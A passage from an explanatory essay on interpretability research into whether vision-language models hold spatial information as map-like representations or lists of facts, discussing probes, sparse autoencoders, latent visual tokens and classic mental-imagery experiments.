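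The conversion does not always happen. Separate averages had some success in identifying a pedestrian's walking direction at five metres in the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but no satisfactory explicit signal appeared later in any of the models. In this case, the arrangement contained at least part of the answer, but the language model failed to extract it.

At twenty metres or more, the probes could not read the blinkers well, even with a separate average for each half of the picture. Theodoridis and colleagues attribute this to the encoder. Averaging may contribute, because a distant blinker affects very few of the tokens in its half and the average dilutes its signal. But the explicit signal in the language model was also missing at these distances, which makes it more likely that the encoder loses the information.

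They call a failure perceptual when the information is not linearly readable at the end of the model, and cognitive when it is readable but the answer is still wrong. InternVL3.5 showed a cognitive failure at five metres. Its answers about the blinkers were close to chance, while a probe on the last token's vector in the final layer was almost perfect. The model computes the scores for the possible next words from that vector in a single linear step, so the vector distinguished left from right along a direction that did not favour the correct word.

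### Reasoning with image-like tokens

Most models can reason at length only by producing text, so they have to put intermediate results about a scene into words. Some newer models can also produce a short run of continuous vectors, called latent tokens, before they return to text. Developers train the model to make these vectors resemble the encoder's features for a helpful intermediate picture, such as an enlarged part of the original. If this works as intended, the model can keep a kind of mental image and use it in later steps.

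In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) replaced the latent tokens of four such models with zeros, random noise or features from an unrelated picture, or removed them. On two benchmarks that include spatial questions, each model's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its original level under at least one of these changes. Giving the models the correct features also made little difference. The models seem to have learned to ignore the tokens, probably because an enlarged part of a picture contains nothing that the original doesn't.

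The researchers therefore built a task in which the intermediate picture would help. The model saw two Tetris-like shapes, the second a rotated version of the first, and had to choose which of four options showed a third shape after the same rotation. The intermediate picture showed the rotation. A model trained on the task was right 86 per cent of the time with latent tokens computed from that picture and 26 per cent of the time with random noise instead, where chance was 25 per cent. So a language model can use spatial content from image-like tokens.

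But the model scored only 33 per cent when it used latent tokens it had produced itself, about the same as a version trained with empty placeholder tokens. The tokens it produced were nearly identical from one problem to the next, with an average similarity of 0.98.

Even at 86 per cent, the model might not have used the tokens as a picture. The tokens might have encoded "a quarter turn clockwise" along a single direction, regardless of their arrangement. Shuffling the correct tokens, or swapping the tokens for two parts of the intermediate picture, would help to distinguish these possibilities. Replacing all the tokens with noise does not, because it destroys both kinds of information.

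Other studies also give reason to doubt that latent tokens work as mental images. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the latent tokens of one model, Monet, were not enough to answer new questions about the same regions of a picture. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports that keeping only the markers at the start and end of the latent block preserved 78 to 100 per cent of the improvement from latent tokens in several settings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the change of mode that the markers trigger, not from the content between them.

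### Can sentences capture what a map represents?

If a model has a map-like representation, a researcher who describes its content in sentences may leave some of that content out.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses this as part of a larger programme, which aims to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its internal workings. These attitudes are which propositions the system treats as true, likely or desirable. Chalmers argues that researchers need to know them as well as which concepts are active, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

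His main challenge for the field is thought logging, which means building a tool that lists a system's propositional attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. For a vision-language model looking at our picture, an entry might be "Judgement (credence 0.99): the square is to the left of the circle".

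Chalmers does not think the states in such a log must be built like sentences. A mouse's map-like representation of places also represents the world as being a certain way, accurately or inaccurately. He counts such states as generalized propositional attitudes. One might specify their contents as spatial structures or as sets of possible worlds, namely those in which the map is accurate.

Some maps translate easily into sentences. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play Othello. Researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations, and when they changed the activations for a square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Because the board is already a digital map, with 64 squares that are each black, white or empty, 64 sentences can give the whole position.

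Perception is harder to log, and Chalmers tentatively suggests two ways to do it. One is to use special tools that convey the rich content directly, for example by giving the interpreter an experience of redness. The other is to settle for a less rich description, such as a mathematical specification of redness. A drawing of a scene's layout would be a modest version of the first, and a list of coordinates would be an example of the second.

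How much spatial information a description loses depends on the kind of sentences it uses. For example, a picture of 384 × 384 pixels might contain ten objects, no two of them in the same row or column of pixels. A log could describe the layout with one sentence for each of the 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of objects, such as "the cup is above and to the left of the key". It could also give each object's coordinates.

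| What the log states | Sentences | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| The relation between every pair | 45 | The order from left to right and from top to bottom |
| The relation between neighbours in each order | 9 + 9 = 18 | The same, by inference |
| The coordinates of every object | 10 | Both orders and all distances and angles |

The main problem is that the relations leave out distance. A reader of the first two logs cannot tell which two objects are closest together, or whether the cup is next to the key or at the other end of the picture. The number of sentences matters less, since a reader who can infer that a is left of c from "a is left of b" and "b is left of c" learns as much from 18 sentences as from 45.

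The relations preserve only about a quarter of the information in the coordinates. Choosing one of 384 values takes about 8.6 bits, so the 20 coordinates contain about 172 bits. Ten objects can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways along each axis, so specifying their order takes about 21.8 bits per axis, or about 44 bits for both.

Pairwise facts are also easier to get wrong than coordinates. For ten objects in a row, the 45 yes-or-no facts about which of two objects is further left allow 2⁴⁵ combinations, about 35 trillion. Only one in ten million of these describes a possible row, whereas even wrong coordinates describe a possible layout. Suppose a logging tool decodes each pair separately and is right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 45 are right is 0.99⁴⁵, or 64 per cent. A single error about two neighbours swaps them, but a single error about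 two objects with a third between them makes the log inconsistent.

Sentences can express the layout of separate objects to any precision if they give coordinates. Coordinates can also describe surfaces and outlines without clear boundaries, though this would take many more numbers. Chalmers's second suggestion is therefore workable for spatial content. However, a log in ordinary relational language would make a model with a detailed map appear to have only a list of relations.

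It is less clear which contents belong in the log. Chalmers notes that many theories of mental content appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. In vision-language models, these two criteria can give different answers. For example, Zou and Marttinen's probe read the right depth order from pictures that Qwen3-VL-8B mostly got wrong. A log based on information would record the correct depth order, while one based on use might record the opposite. Much of the spatial content in the encoder's grid is similarly available, but later layers use it only for some questions.

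Even a complete and accurate log would not settle the question of format. Chalmers points out that a system can have propositional attitudes without a "language of thought", an internal code built like sentences. An entry such as At(a, 96, 192) is consistent with either a map or a list of coordinates. He also proposes mechanism logging, which would record the mechanism behind each attitude. Only that kind of entry could distinguish a map from a list.

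## What can linear probes and sparse autoencoders show, and what do they miss?

Researchers who want to know whether a model's image features form a map or a list mostly use linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Both tools pick out separate concepts, but a map's content lies partly in the relations between its parts, so either tool could work well on a map without revealing that the features form a map.

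### A map and a list can pass the same probe

According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers variously take a probe's high accuracy to mean that a representation is good, or that the information in it is readable or extractable. None of these conclusions is about whether the representation is map-like or discrete.

To see why, suppose that the 144 image tokens of our red square and blue circle form a perfect map. Write them end to end as one long vector h, and suppose a linear probe Wh correctly reads that the square is on the left. Now rotate h in its high-dimensional space with a matrix R. Each number in Rh is generally a mixture of numbers from all the tokens, so no part of it stands for a place in the scene any more. But since RᵀR is the identity matrix,

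Wh = (WRᵀ)(Rh)

A probe with weights WRᵀ is therefore exactly as accurate on the scrambled vector as W was on the map. The usual penalty on large weights is also the same for both probes, because rotating the weights doesn't change their overall size.

So the accuracy of a probe that receives all the tokens doesn't measure how the information is divided among them. To learn that, researchers must restrict what the probe receives. Darcet and colleagues probed single tokens for their place in the grid, and Theodoridis and colleagues compared one overall average with separate averages for the left and right halves. The rotation would ruin both results.

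### Harding's criteria

An accurate probe also leaves open whether the model uses what the probe reads. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for this. She divides a model into an earlier part, which produces the activations, and a later part, which reads them. The activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

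- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe is enough for the first criterion. If H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, then

information about Z in h ≥ H(Z) − the probe's average loss

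For example, if the square is on the left in half the pictures, H(Z) is one bit. If a probe's average loss on new pictures is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about which side the square is on.

Testing whether a model uses information about a property requires intervening on its activations. The researcher removes some of this information, leaving the activations otherwise the same, and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the change to make every successful and plausible stand-in less certain about the property. She suggests that plausible stand-ins are linear and no larger than necessary, but allows exceptions.

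Spatial relations may well be an exception, because attention layers compare tokens with one another. A linear probe on a single token approximates this comparison poorly, so an intervention that makes all such probes fail could still leave the relation intact.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. In an example Harding invented, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires the model to have an internal state that can misrepresent parts of speech. In vision-language models, the position tags that Kang and colleagues found on words are a good candidate for a state that can misrepresent position, since they were further from the objects' true positions when the model answered incorrectly.

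*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding makes claims about representation less general by tying representation to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes.

All three criteria concern whether activations represent a property, such as the square being on the left, and either a map or a list of coordinates could meet them. Williams and colleagues mention alternative theories that, like Shea's, appeal to structural correspondences. These theories suit maps better because they require evidence about many relations at once.

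### Control tasks

Probes may also learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the vectors of the language model ELMo. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can only do this by memorising each word's label. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels its selectivity.

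| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost anything about the words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to encode a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

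*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. If every occurrence of a word has the same random label, the label depends on the word's identity, which the activations may encode very clearly. A high score on this control task can therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe's capacity.

This problem can be useful for studying image tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for probes on a language model's chain of reasoning. The first assigns one random label to all states at the same position in the chain, so a probe can succeed only by decoding position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which shows how much the probe relies on information other than position.

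Both would work on a grid of patches. Cui and colleagues found vertical strips in the background. A control that gives each column a random label would measure how well a probe can predict those strips from the column alone. The related method in *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a representation adds to a baseline. Dan applies the same logic by comparing floor-plan probes with measurements from the flat picture.

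### Random networks can pass too

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a probe can succeed even when the encoder has learned nothing. A network with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of them, some weighted sum will come close to an object's position, just as a weighted sum of enough random waves can approximate almost any smooth function.

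This argument concerns what happens as the number of features grows without limit, so they tested how many are needed. They turned two coordinates into 256 random cosine waves, passed these through a small network, and tried to read the coordinates from its output. With random weights, the readout was almost perfect once the network was about 100 units wide.

They propose checking three further things. The main one, reverse predictivity, runs the regression backwards and asks how much of the variation in the activations a linear function of the properties can explain. They also check whether the directions in which activations vary most are linear functions of the properties, and whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another. In the simulation, all the 1,024-unit networks gave a nearly perfect ordinary readout, but their reverse scores differed:

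| Network | Variation in activations explained by the coordinates |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the coordinates | 0.78 |
| Trained the same way, with a penalty on large weights | 0.99 |

They then tested real encoders on drawn scenes of four people and two animals, with 10,000 scenes in each of two styles. A linear probe on DINOv3's summary token explained 88 per cent of the variation in the figures' twelve coordinates. When the same network had random weights, the probe explained 33 per cent, or 66 per cent when better tuned. In reverse, the coordinates explained 18 per cent of the variation in the trained network's summary token and 2 per cent in the random network's.

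Neither reverse score could have reached 100 per cent, because the activations varied in more than twelve directions. In one style, the trained network could have scored at most 61 per cent, and it scored about a third of that. Probes also transferred partly between styles. When probes trained on the average patch token were applied to another style, the correlation between predicted and true coordinates fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one.

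Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the encoders lie between a random feature map and a network organised mainly around the chosen properties. This seems right for these scenes, although the comparison with random networks was less consistent on some standard test sets. Larger versions of DINOv3 gave better readouts, but the coordinates accounted for a smaller share of their variation. This isn't necessarily a defect, since a general-purpose encoder has to represent much more than the twelve coordinates that place the figures.

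A low reverse score does not count against a map, because a perfect map can have one. Suppose a map consists of twelve numbers, one for each column of the picture, with a 1 in the column that contains the object and 0 in the others. A linear probe can recover the column number x exactly:

x = 1m₁ + 2m₂ + … + 12m₁₂

In reverse, however, a linear function of x explains only 1/(12 − 1), or 9 per cent, of the variation in the twelve numbers if the object is equally likely to be in any column. A list that stores x as a single number would score 100 per cent. Dividing each score by the highest possible score for that encoding would hide this difference, since the map's highest possible score is also 9 per cent. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that properties encoded faithfully along a curve score low too. Their main results come from summary tokens and averages, which have no spatial parts,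 so these results do not show whether the patch tokens form a map.

### Linearly encoded but not linearly readable

Probes can also miss information that is present. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between linearly encoded and linearly readable concepts. A concept is linearly encoded if it adds its own direction, scaled by its strength, to the activation vector. It is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the activations recovers that strength. When there are more concepts than dimensions, every concept can be linearly encoded without being linearly readable.

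Take three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each concept has a strength z between 0 and 1, and at most two concepts are active at once. The activation is h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃. Here are three possible cases.

| z₁, z₂, z₃ | h | h · d₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1, 0 | (−0.3, 0.87) | −0.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 1 | (−0.3, −0.87) | −0.3 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.3 | (−0.3, 0) | −0.3 |

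Concept 1 is active in the first two rows but not in the third. The third point lies exactly halfway between the other two, so any straight line with those two on one side also has the third on that side. Therefore, no linear probe can separate the cases with concept 1 from those without it.

But the strengths can still be recovered. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves h unchanged. Many sets of strengths therefore fit the same activation, but only one of them has no negative values and at least one zero. It is

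zᵢ = ⅔ (h · dᵢ − the smallest of the three dot products)

In the first row, the dot products are −0.3, 0.9 and −0.6, which correctly give 0.2, 1 and 0. Finding the smallest value is a nonlinear step, so a linear probe cannot do it.

Testing the probe may not reveal this failure. Suppose the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The straight line through d₂ then perfectly separates the cases with concept 1 from the others. When concepts 1 and 3 appear together, this probe misses concept 1 whenever concept 3 is stronger, which is half the time if their strengths have the same distribution.

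For a more realistic case, with a million concepts of which 100 are active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear decoding needs roughly 920 dimensions and linear decoding roughly 20,000, leaving out constant factors. Many language models have about 4,000 dimensions. So a vision-language model may represent a spatial relation even when a linear probe fails to find it.

In simulations with up to 10,000 concepts, decoding each activation separately with the true directions was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations of concepts. Learning the directions was the main obstacle. With up to 500 concepts, a classical method that learned them was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe when there were more concepts. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations. Replacing their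 encoders with the slower method of decoding each activation separately did not help much, because many of the directions the autoencoders had learned were wrong.

There is less evidence from real models. On eight text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8 per cent, a linear probe 95.6 and a sparse autoencoder 94.6. These tasks did not involve new combinations of known concepts, so they could not test for the failure seen in the simulations.

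### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A typical sparse autoencoder computes the strengths z from an activation h in one linear step and sets negative values to zero. During training, it adjusts that step and the dictionary of directions to minimise

‖h − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ)‖² + λR(z)

averaged over many activations, where R(z) grows with the amount of activity in the code and λ sets how much this matters. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest elements.

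In the plane with three concepts, concept 1 can be active when h points anywhere within a 240° range. A unit with a single linear step and a cut-off is active only on one side of a straight line, so no single unit can match concept 1, even if the dictionary contains the three correct directions.

A sparse autoencoder's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active elements, but it doesn't reward representing a continuous property with a single group of elements. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such properties lie on curved surfaces, as evidence from vision encoders suggests some do. An autoencoder captures a surface if the same small group of elements reconstructs every point on it, and the group has no more elements than the flat space around the surface has dimensions. For example, two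 elements could reconstruct a circle centred away from zero, with strengths like 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ.

The alternative is tiling, in which different elements cover different regions of the surface. Bhalla and colleagues call it shattering if the regions hardly overlap, so moving along the surface replaces one active element with another. They call it dilution if many redundant elements overlap and no small group can account for the whole surface.

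### Eight colours from one circle

Shattering can make a continuous property look discrete. Suppose a token encodes hue as a point on a circle of radius one, and an autoencoder has eight directions in that plane, 45° apart, and keeps only the one that best matches the hue. Each direction then covers 45° of the circle, and its strength is the cosine of the angle between it and the hue.

| Hue | Active element | Strength | Left out of the reconstruction |
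|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20° | 0° | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 25° | 45° | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 45° | 45° | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The token has no boundaries between colours, because it moves by the same amount over every five degrees of hue. Yet the autoencoder's code switches to a different element between hues of 20° and 25°. A researcher looking at the dictionary would find eight elements that are never active together. The pictures that activate each one most would all be close to a single hue, such as red or cyan. An active element's strength is always between 0.92 and 1, so each element looks either on or off. The autoencoder would also pass the usual test of quality, because its reconstruction misses only 5 per cent of the variation on average.

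The missing 5 per cent contains the difference between the token and the nearest of the eight directions. If the token contained only one of eight labels, this remainder would not vary with the shade. A researcher can therefore check for a hidden circle by changing the hue in small steps and measuring both the token and the autoencoder's code. Later layers might still respond only to eight broad colours, and testing that would require an intervention.

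### Finding the groups again

Bhalla and colleagues tested real autoencoders on activations they had built from known surfaces. They used eight kinds of surface, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and line segments, with six versions of each. Each activation had 128 dimensions and was a sum of points from a few of these 48 surfaces. The autoencoders had dictionaries of 512 elements, and the researchers varied how many could be active at once. The autoencoders captured the surfaces best with about four active elements. The surfaces shattered when fewer were active and became diluted when there were more.

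Even without capture, the researchers could often recover which elements belonged to the same surface. They recorded each element as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ)

Here bᵢ accounts for how often element i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between elements i and j. The links are mostly positive when a surface is captured, negative when it is shattered and mixed when it is diluted. Strong links of either sign indicate a group, and grouping elements this way recovered the shapes of the artificial surfaces without using labels.

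All their evidence from a real model comes from text. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences that varied one quantity, such as a temperature, a year or a colour code, and trained five kinds of autoencoder on its activations. None captured the resulting curves compactly, and the typical result was dilution. On the curve for years, for instance, many elements responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

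When the researchers moved the activations in small steps along a curve, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the curves were not just artefacts of how the activations were plotted. The grouping method found elements for temperature, colour and political bias, and another group related to uncertainty in scientific writing. Grouping elements by direction worked less well than grouping them by activity, probably because elements that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions.

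However, grouping alone does not establish that a property is continuous. The eight elements for hue form a group because they exclude one another, which gives them negative links. Eight unrelated labels would form a group for the same reason if every token had exactly one of them. Bhalla and colleagues themselves treat the method as an unreliable workaround to use until there are tools that look for whole surfaces directly.

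It is unclear how much of this applies to image tokens. Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders on DINOv2 and DINOv3 and also found signs of continuous structure, but nobody has reported the same capture and grouping tests on the patch tokens inside a vision-language model.

### What a token-by-token dictionary leaves out

Capturing every surface perfectly would not settle whether the tokens form a map. A sparse autoencoder usually processes one token at a time, so for a picture with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, its training objective is a sum:

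Σₜ [‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)]

where ĥₜ is the reconstruction of token t. The order of the terms makes no difference to a sum. If somebody shuffled the tokens of every training picture after the encoder, the objective would favour exactly the same dictionary.

Researchers often plot where a dictionary element is active. The plot may match an object closely, which is evidence about what each token contains. But the plot has a spatial layout because the researcher puts each token's code back in its place in the grid. Suppose two language models receive tokens from the same encoder, and one uses their arrangement while the other ignores it. The dictionary for the encoder's output and the plots are the same for both, so they can't show which model uses the arrangement.

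*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes the general problem as a limit of treating activations as a bag of features. A sum of features leaves out the relations between them, and CLIP's pooled vector has the same problem. A network can avoid this by encoding the relation in a pair of tokens, but a method that looks at each token separately could then miss it.

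Indices that bind words to objects could be especially hard to find. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that such an index only needs to be similar for things that belong together and different for things that do not. Its value could be effectively random from one input to the next. No fixed direction would then represent "object a", so a dictionary and a probe on single tokens might both miss the signal, while comparing two tokens could reveal it immediately. The pairwise probes of Li and colleagues compare patches in this way.

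A dictionary can also have the opposite problem and include the same concept several times. Suppose a token's vector is x + Ay, where x encodes the colour of its own patch, y encodes the colour of the patch to its left, and A is a fixed matrix. An autoencoder would probably find one direction for "red here" and another for "red on the left", and the dictionary wouldn't show that both concern the same colour. With ten colours, and four neighbouring patches encoded as well as the token's own, the dictionary would have fifty elements instead of ten.

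These duplicates could provide evidence about spatial structure. If a single matrix turned "red here" into "red on the left", "blue here" into "blue on the left", and did the same for every other colour, it would encode the relation "on the left". Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for such matrices, but their arguments are theoretical and they present them as conjectures.

### Reading is different from control

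Even a clean dictionary may not match how a model uses its concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area). They trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models. Most dictionary elements responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many elements, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

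They then changed the element that correlated best with each concept, and this often altered several other concepts in the model's output. So an element that appears to represent only "past tense" may have much broader effects on the model. The same could be true of an element for "left" in an image token, even if its activity follows the left side of the picture perfectly.

The effects of separate elements also need not add up. The reconstruction adds the directions together, but *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make one element strengthen or suppress the effect of another. A researcher therefore can't predict what happens when "red" and "square" both change just from the results of changing each separately.

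### What the tools preserve

Despite these problems, neither tool necessarily destroys a map. Bhalla and colleagues argue that if an autoencoder reconstructs activations well, its codes must preserve their geometry, even if it is hard to see. Layout can also be preserved, because anyone who has the dictionary and each token's code and grid position can approximately rebuild the whole grid. The layout is lost only when the researcher pools the codes into a list of concepts.

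Individual elements may also matter less than they seem to. In Llama, different autoencoders learned different elements for the same curve, but their codes, taken together, gave very similar coordinates along it. The instability of dictionaries is therefore a weaker objection if the researcher interprets groups of elements rather than single ones.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction has to be accurate enough for the question being studied. The autoencoder could miss most of a signal for position or depth that is important to later layers, because how much a signal varies is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

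Researchers are also extending both tools. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for interactions between features to the reconstruction, so a combination such as "red" and "square" can contribute something that neither does alone. Probes can take two tokens as input, and researchers can test them against position controls.

Wattenberg and Viégas propose training dictionaries on the differences between tokens, which might reveal features for relations. A picture with 144 image tokens has 10,296 pairs, so there would be plenty of data. If each token is roughly the sum of a content vector c and a position vector p, the difference between two of them is

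h₁ − h₂ = (c₁ − c₂) + (p₁ − p₂)

and a dictionary could well contain an element for "six columns to the left". But the positional encoding alone could produce that element, even for two patches of empty background, and even if the language model never compared their positions. To find out whether the element matters, a researcher would have to change the difference between two tokens and see whether the model's answer about the scene changes with it.

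## Which experiments could tell a map from a list of facts?

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they argued about whether mental images are built like pictures or like sentences. They couldn't look at the representations themselves, so they measured how long people took to answer questions.

### Rotating and scanning mental images

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object in two orientations. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

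When two matching objects had the same orientation, people took about a second to respond. The time rose linearly with the angle between them, reaching four to six seconds at 180°, or roughly 60° per second. All eight people said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning the drawing in its own plane, even though a turn in depth changes the lengths and angles of the lines in the drawing. So if people were rotating something, it was probably more like a model of the object than a copy of the flat drawing.

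In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) studied how people scan a memorised image. Twelve students looked at three letters on a line, covered them, and pictured the line. They focused on one end of the image, moved to a letter the experimenters named, and reported whether it was upper or lower case. On the original line, the letter was about 5, 10 or 15 centimetres from that end, with up to two other letters in between.

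Scanning time increased with both the distance and the number of letters in between, and neither changed the effect of the other. If the students had been going through a list of letters, only the number of letters should have mattered. In a second experiment, with a map of an imaginary island, scanning times also increased with the distance between landmarks.

In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn attributes these timings to people's knowledge that looking across a larger distance takes longer. When asked to imagine doing it, they reproduce what they know, perhaps without noticing. He compares this to imagining a performance of the Minute Waltz, which takes about a minute if done properly, whatever the format of the representation.

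Another of his examples is a box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", not from the wiring. The same box would produce a different pattern if it sent different words. Similarly, if a vision-language model confuses nearby objects more often than distant ones, the cause could be the format of its representations or something in its training data.

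Kosslyn and colleagues also found that distance had no effect when they did not ask people to base every judgement on the image. Kosslyn could explain this by saying that people then used some other representation, and Pylyshyn by saying that they no longer had a reason to simulate looking. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) later reported evidence that people represent mental images and things they see in similar ways, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since Pylyshyn also expects people to imitate seeing.

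His explanation fits the rotation experiment less easily, because Shepard and Metzler never told people to use imagery. But the lack of instruction also makes it less certain that people used it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Some researchers argued that people compare the two objects piece by piece.

### Anderson's argument

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could settle the question. A theory of mental images has to specify both the representations and the processes that use them. Let E be the process that turns a stimulus S into a representation, T the process that transforms it, and D the process that turns the result into a response. According to the theory, the response is D(T(E(S))).

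Suppose that a function f translates every state in a picture theory into a different state in a theory of sentences, and that f⁻¹ translates it back. We can then build processes for the second theory:

E* = fE, T* = fTf⁻¹, D* = Df⁻¹

If we apply them in order, each translation cancels:

D*T*E*(S) = Df⁻¹ fTf⁻¹ fE(S) = DTE(S)

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus, and the same timings if each step in one takes as long as the matching step in the other.

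The new processes can be ordinary. Anderson's example is deciding whether a tilted R is normal or mirrored. In his picture theory, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares that turns in small steps. In his sentence theory, a list describes the letter's lines and gives their angles to its axis, and the process changes one angle in small steps. In both theories, Anderson assumes that the steps are small, and the format doesn't explain why.

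The argument requires f to preserve every distinction in the original theory. A list with a sentence for every pixel would preserve every distinction in our picture of the red square and the blue circle. The list Red(a), Square(a), Blue(b), Circle(b), LeftOf(a, b) would not, because it also fits pictures in which the shapes are further apart. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, counts the assumption of an invertible translation as one of five fallacies in Anderson's argument. This is a good objection to the general claim that behaviour can't distinguish formats, but Anderson could still compare the picture with a much more detailed list.

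Anderson considered other kinds of evidence, including efficiency, which might help because one theory can sometimes imitate another only by assuming that people work more slowly than they could. He also accepted that watching the brain operate on pictures or on propositions would seem to settle the question, but neuroscientists had observed nothing close to this.

### What access to the internals adds

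Researchers can make that kind of observation in a neural network, because they know every number and operation in it. The network carries out T on the 144 image tokens of our picture, comparing them in pairs in the attention steps and processing each one separately in between. One could use some function f to translate the tokens into sentences and describe the computation as fTf⁻¹ on those sentences, but the network doesn't carry out fTf⁻¹. A description explains more if it divides the state into the same parts as the network's operations do.

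Researchers can also change one part of the model's internal state and leave the rest alone. Even if a map and a list of facts support the same answers about every intact picture, they may lead to different answers after the same edit.

Part of Anderson's argument still holds, though. Moving four tokens can also be described as a change to the list, which might mean rewriting dozens of sentences at once. No observation rules this description out. The reason to reject it is parsimony, since it turns one simple change into many coordinated ones.

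The network itself can also compensate for what an experiment removes. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's order information, the language models partly worked out the order in another way. A test can therefore fail because later layers repaired the damage. Any tool a researcher adds, such as a probe or a network that draws pictures from features, may also do some of the translating itself.

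### Cutting out a region

The simplest edit is to replace the tokens in one region with tokens from a blank picture, then ask the model about everything in the scene.

If the features work like a picture, cutting out a region should remove all the information about it. Cutting away the left half of a red square, for example, should leave a narrower red shape. An analogue map would give the same result if the cut went through all its sheets, but if researchers could separate the sheets, they could remove the colour and keep the edges. In a digital map, a cut removes or spares a whole label, so the model should report a whole square or none. In a list, the facts that disappear together need not concern the same place.

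Neo and colleagues ran a test of this kind by removing object tokens, but they measured only whether the model could still identify the object. They did not measure whether its colour, shape and position disappeared together, or what remained after removing half of its tokens.

### Moving a region

To test the layout, a researcher could move a shape's tokens from one end of a row to the other and fill the gap with background. This should reverse all the shape's left–right relations without further edits if the features form a picture or either kind of map, but not if they form a list of pairwise relations.

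Image tokens complicate this test because they can contain information about their original position, so the experiment should change a token's place in the grid and the position information inside it separately. If the answers change with the place in the grid, the language model is using the arrangement of the tokens. If they change with the information inside the tokens, the tokens may be more like entries in a list of coordinates.

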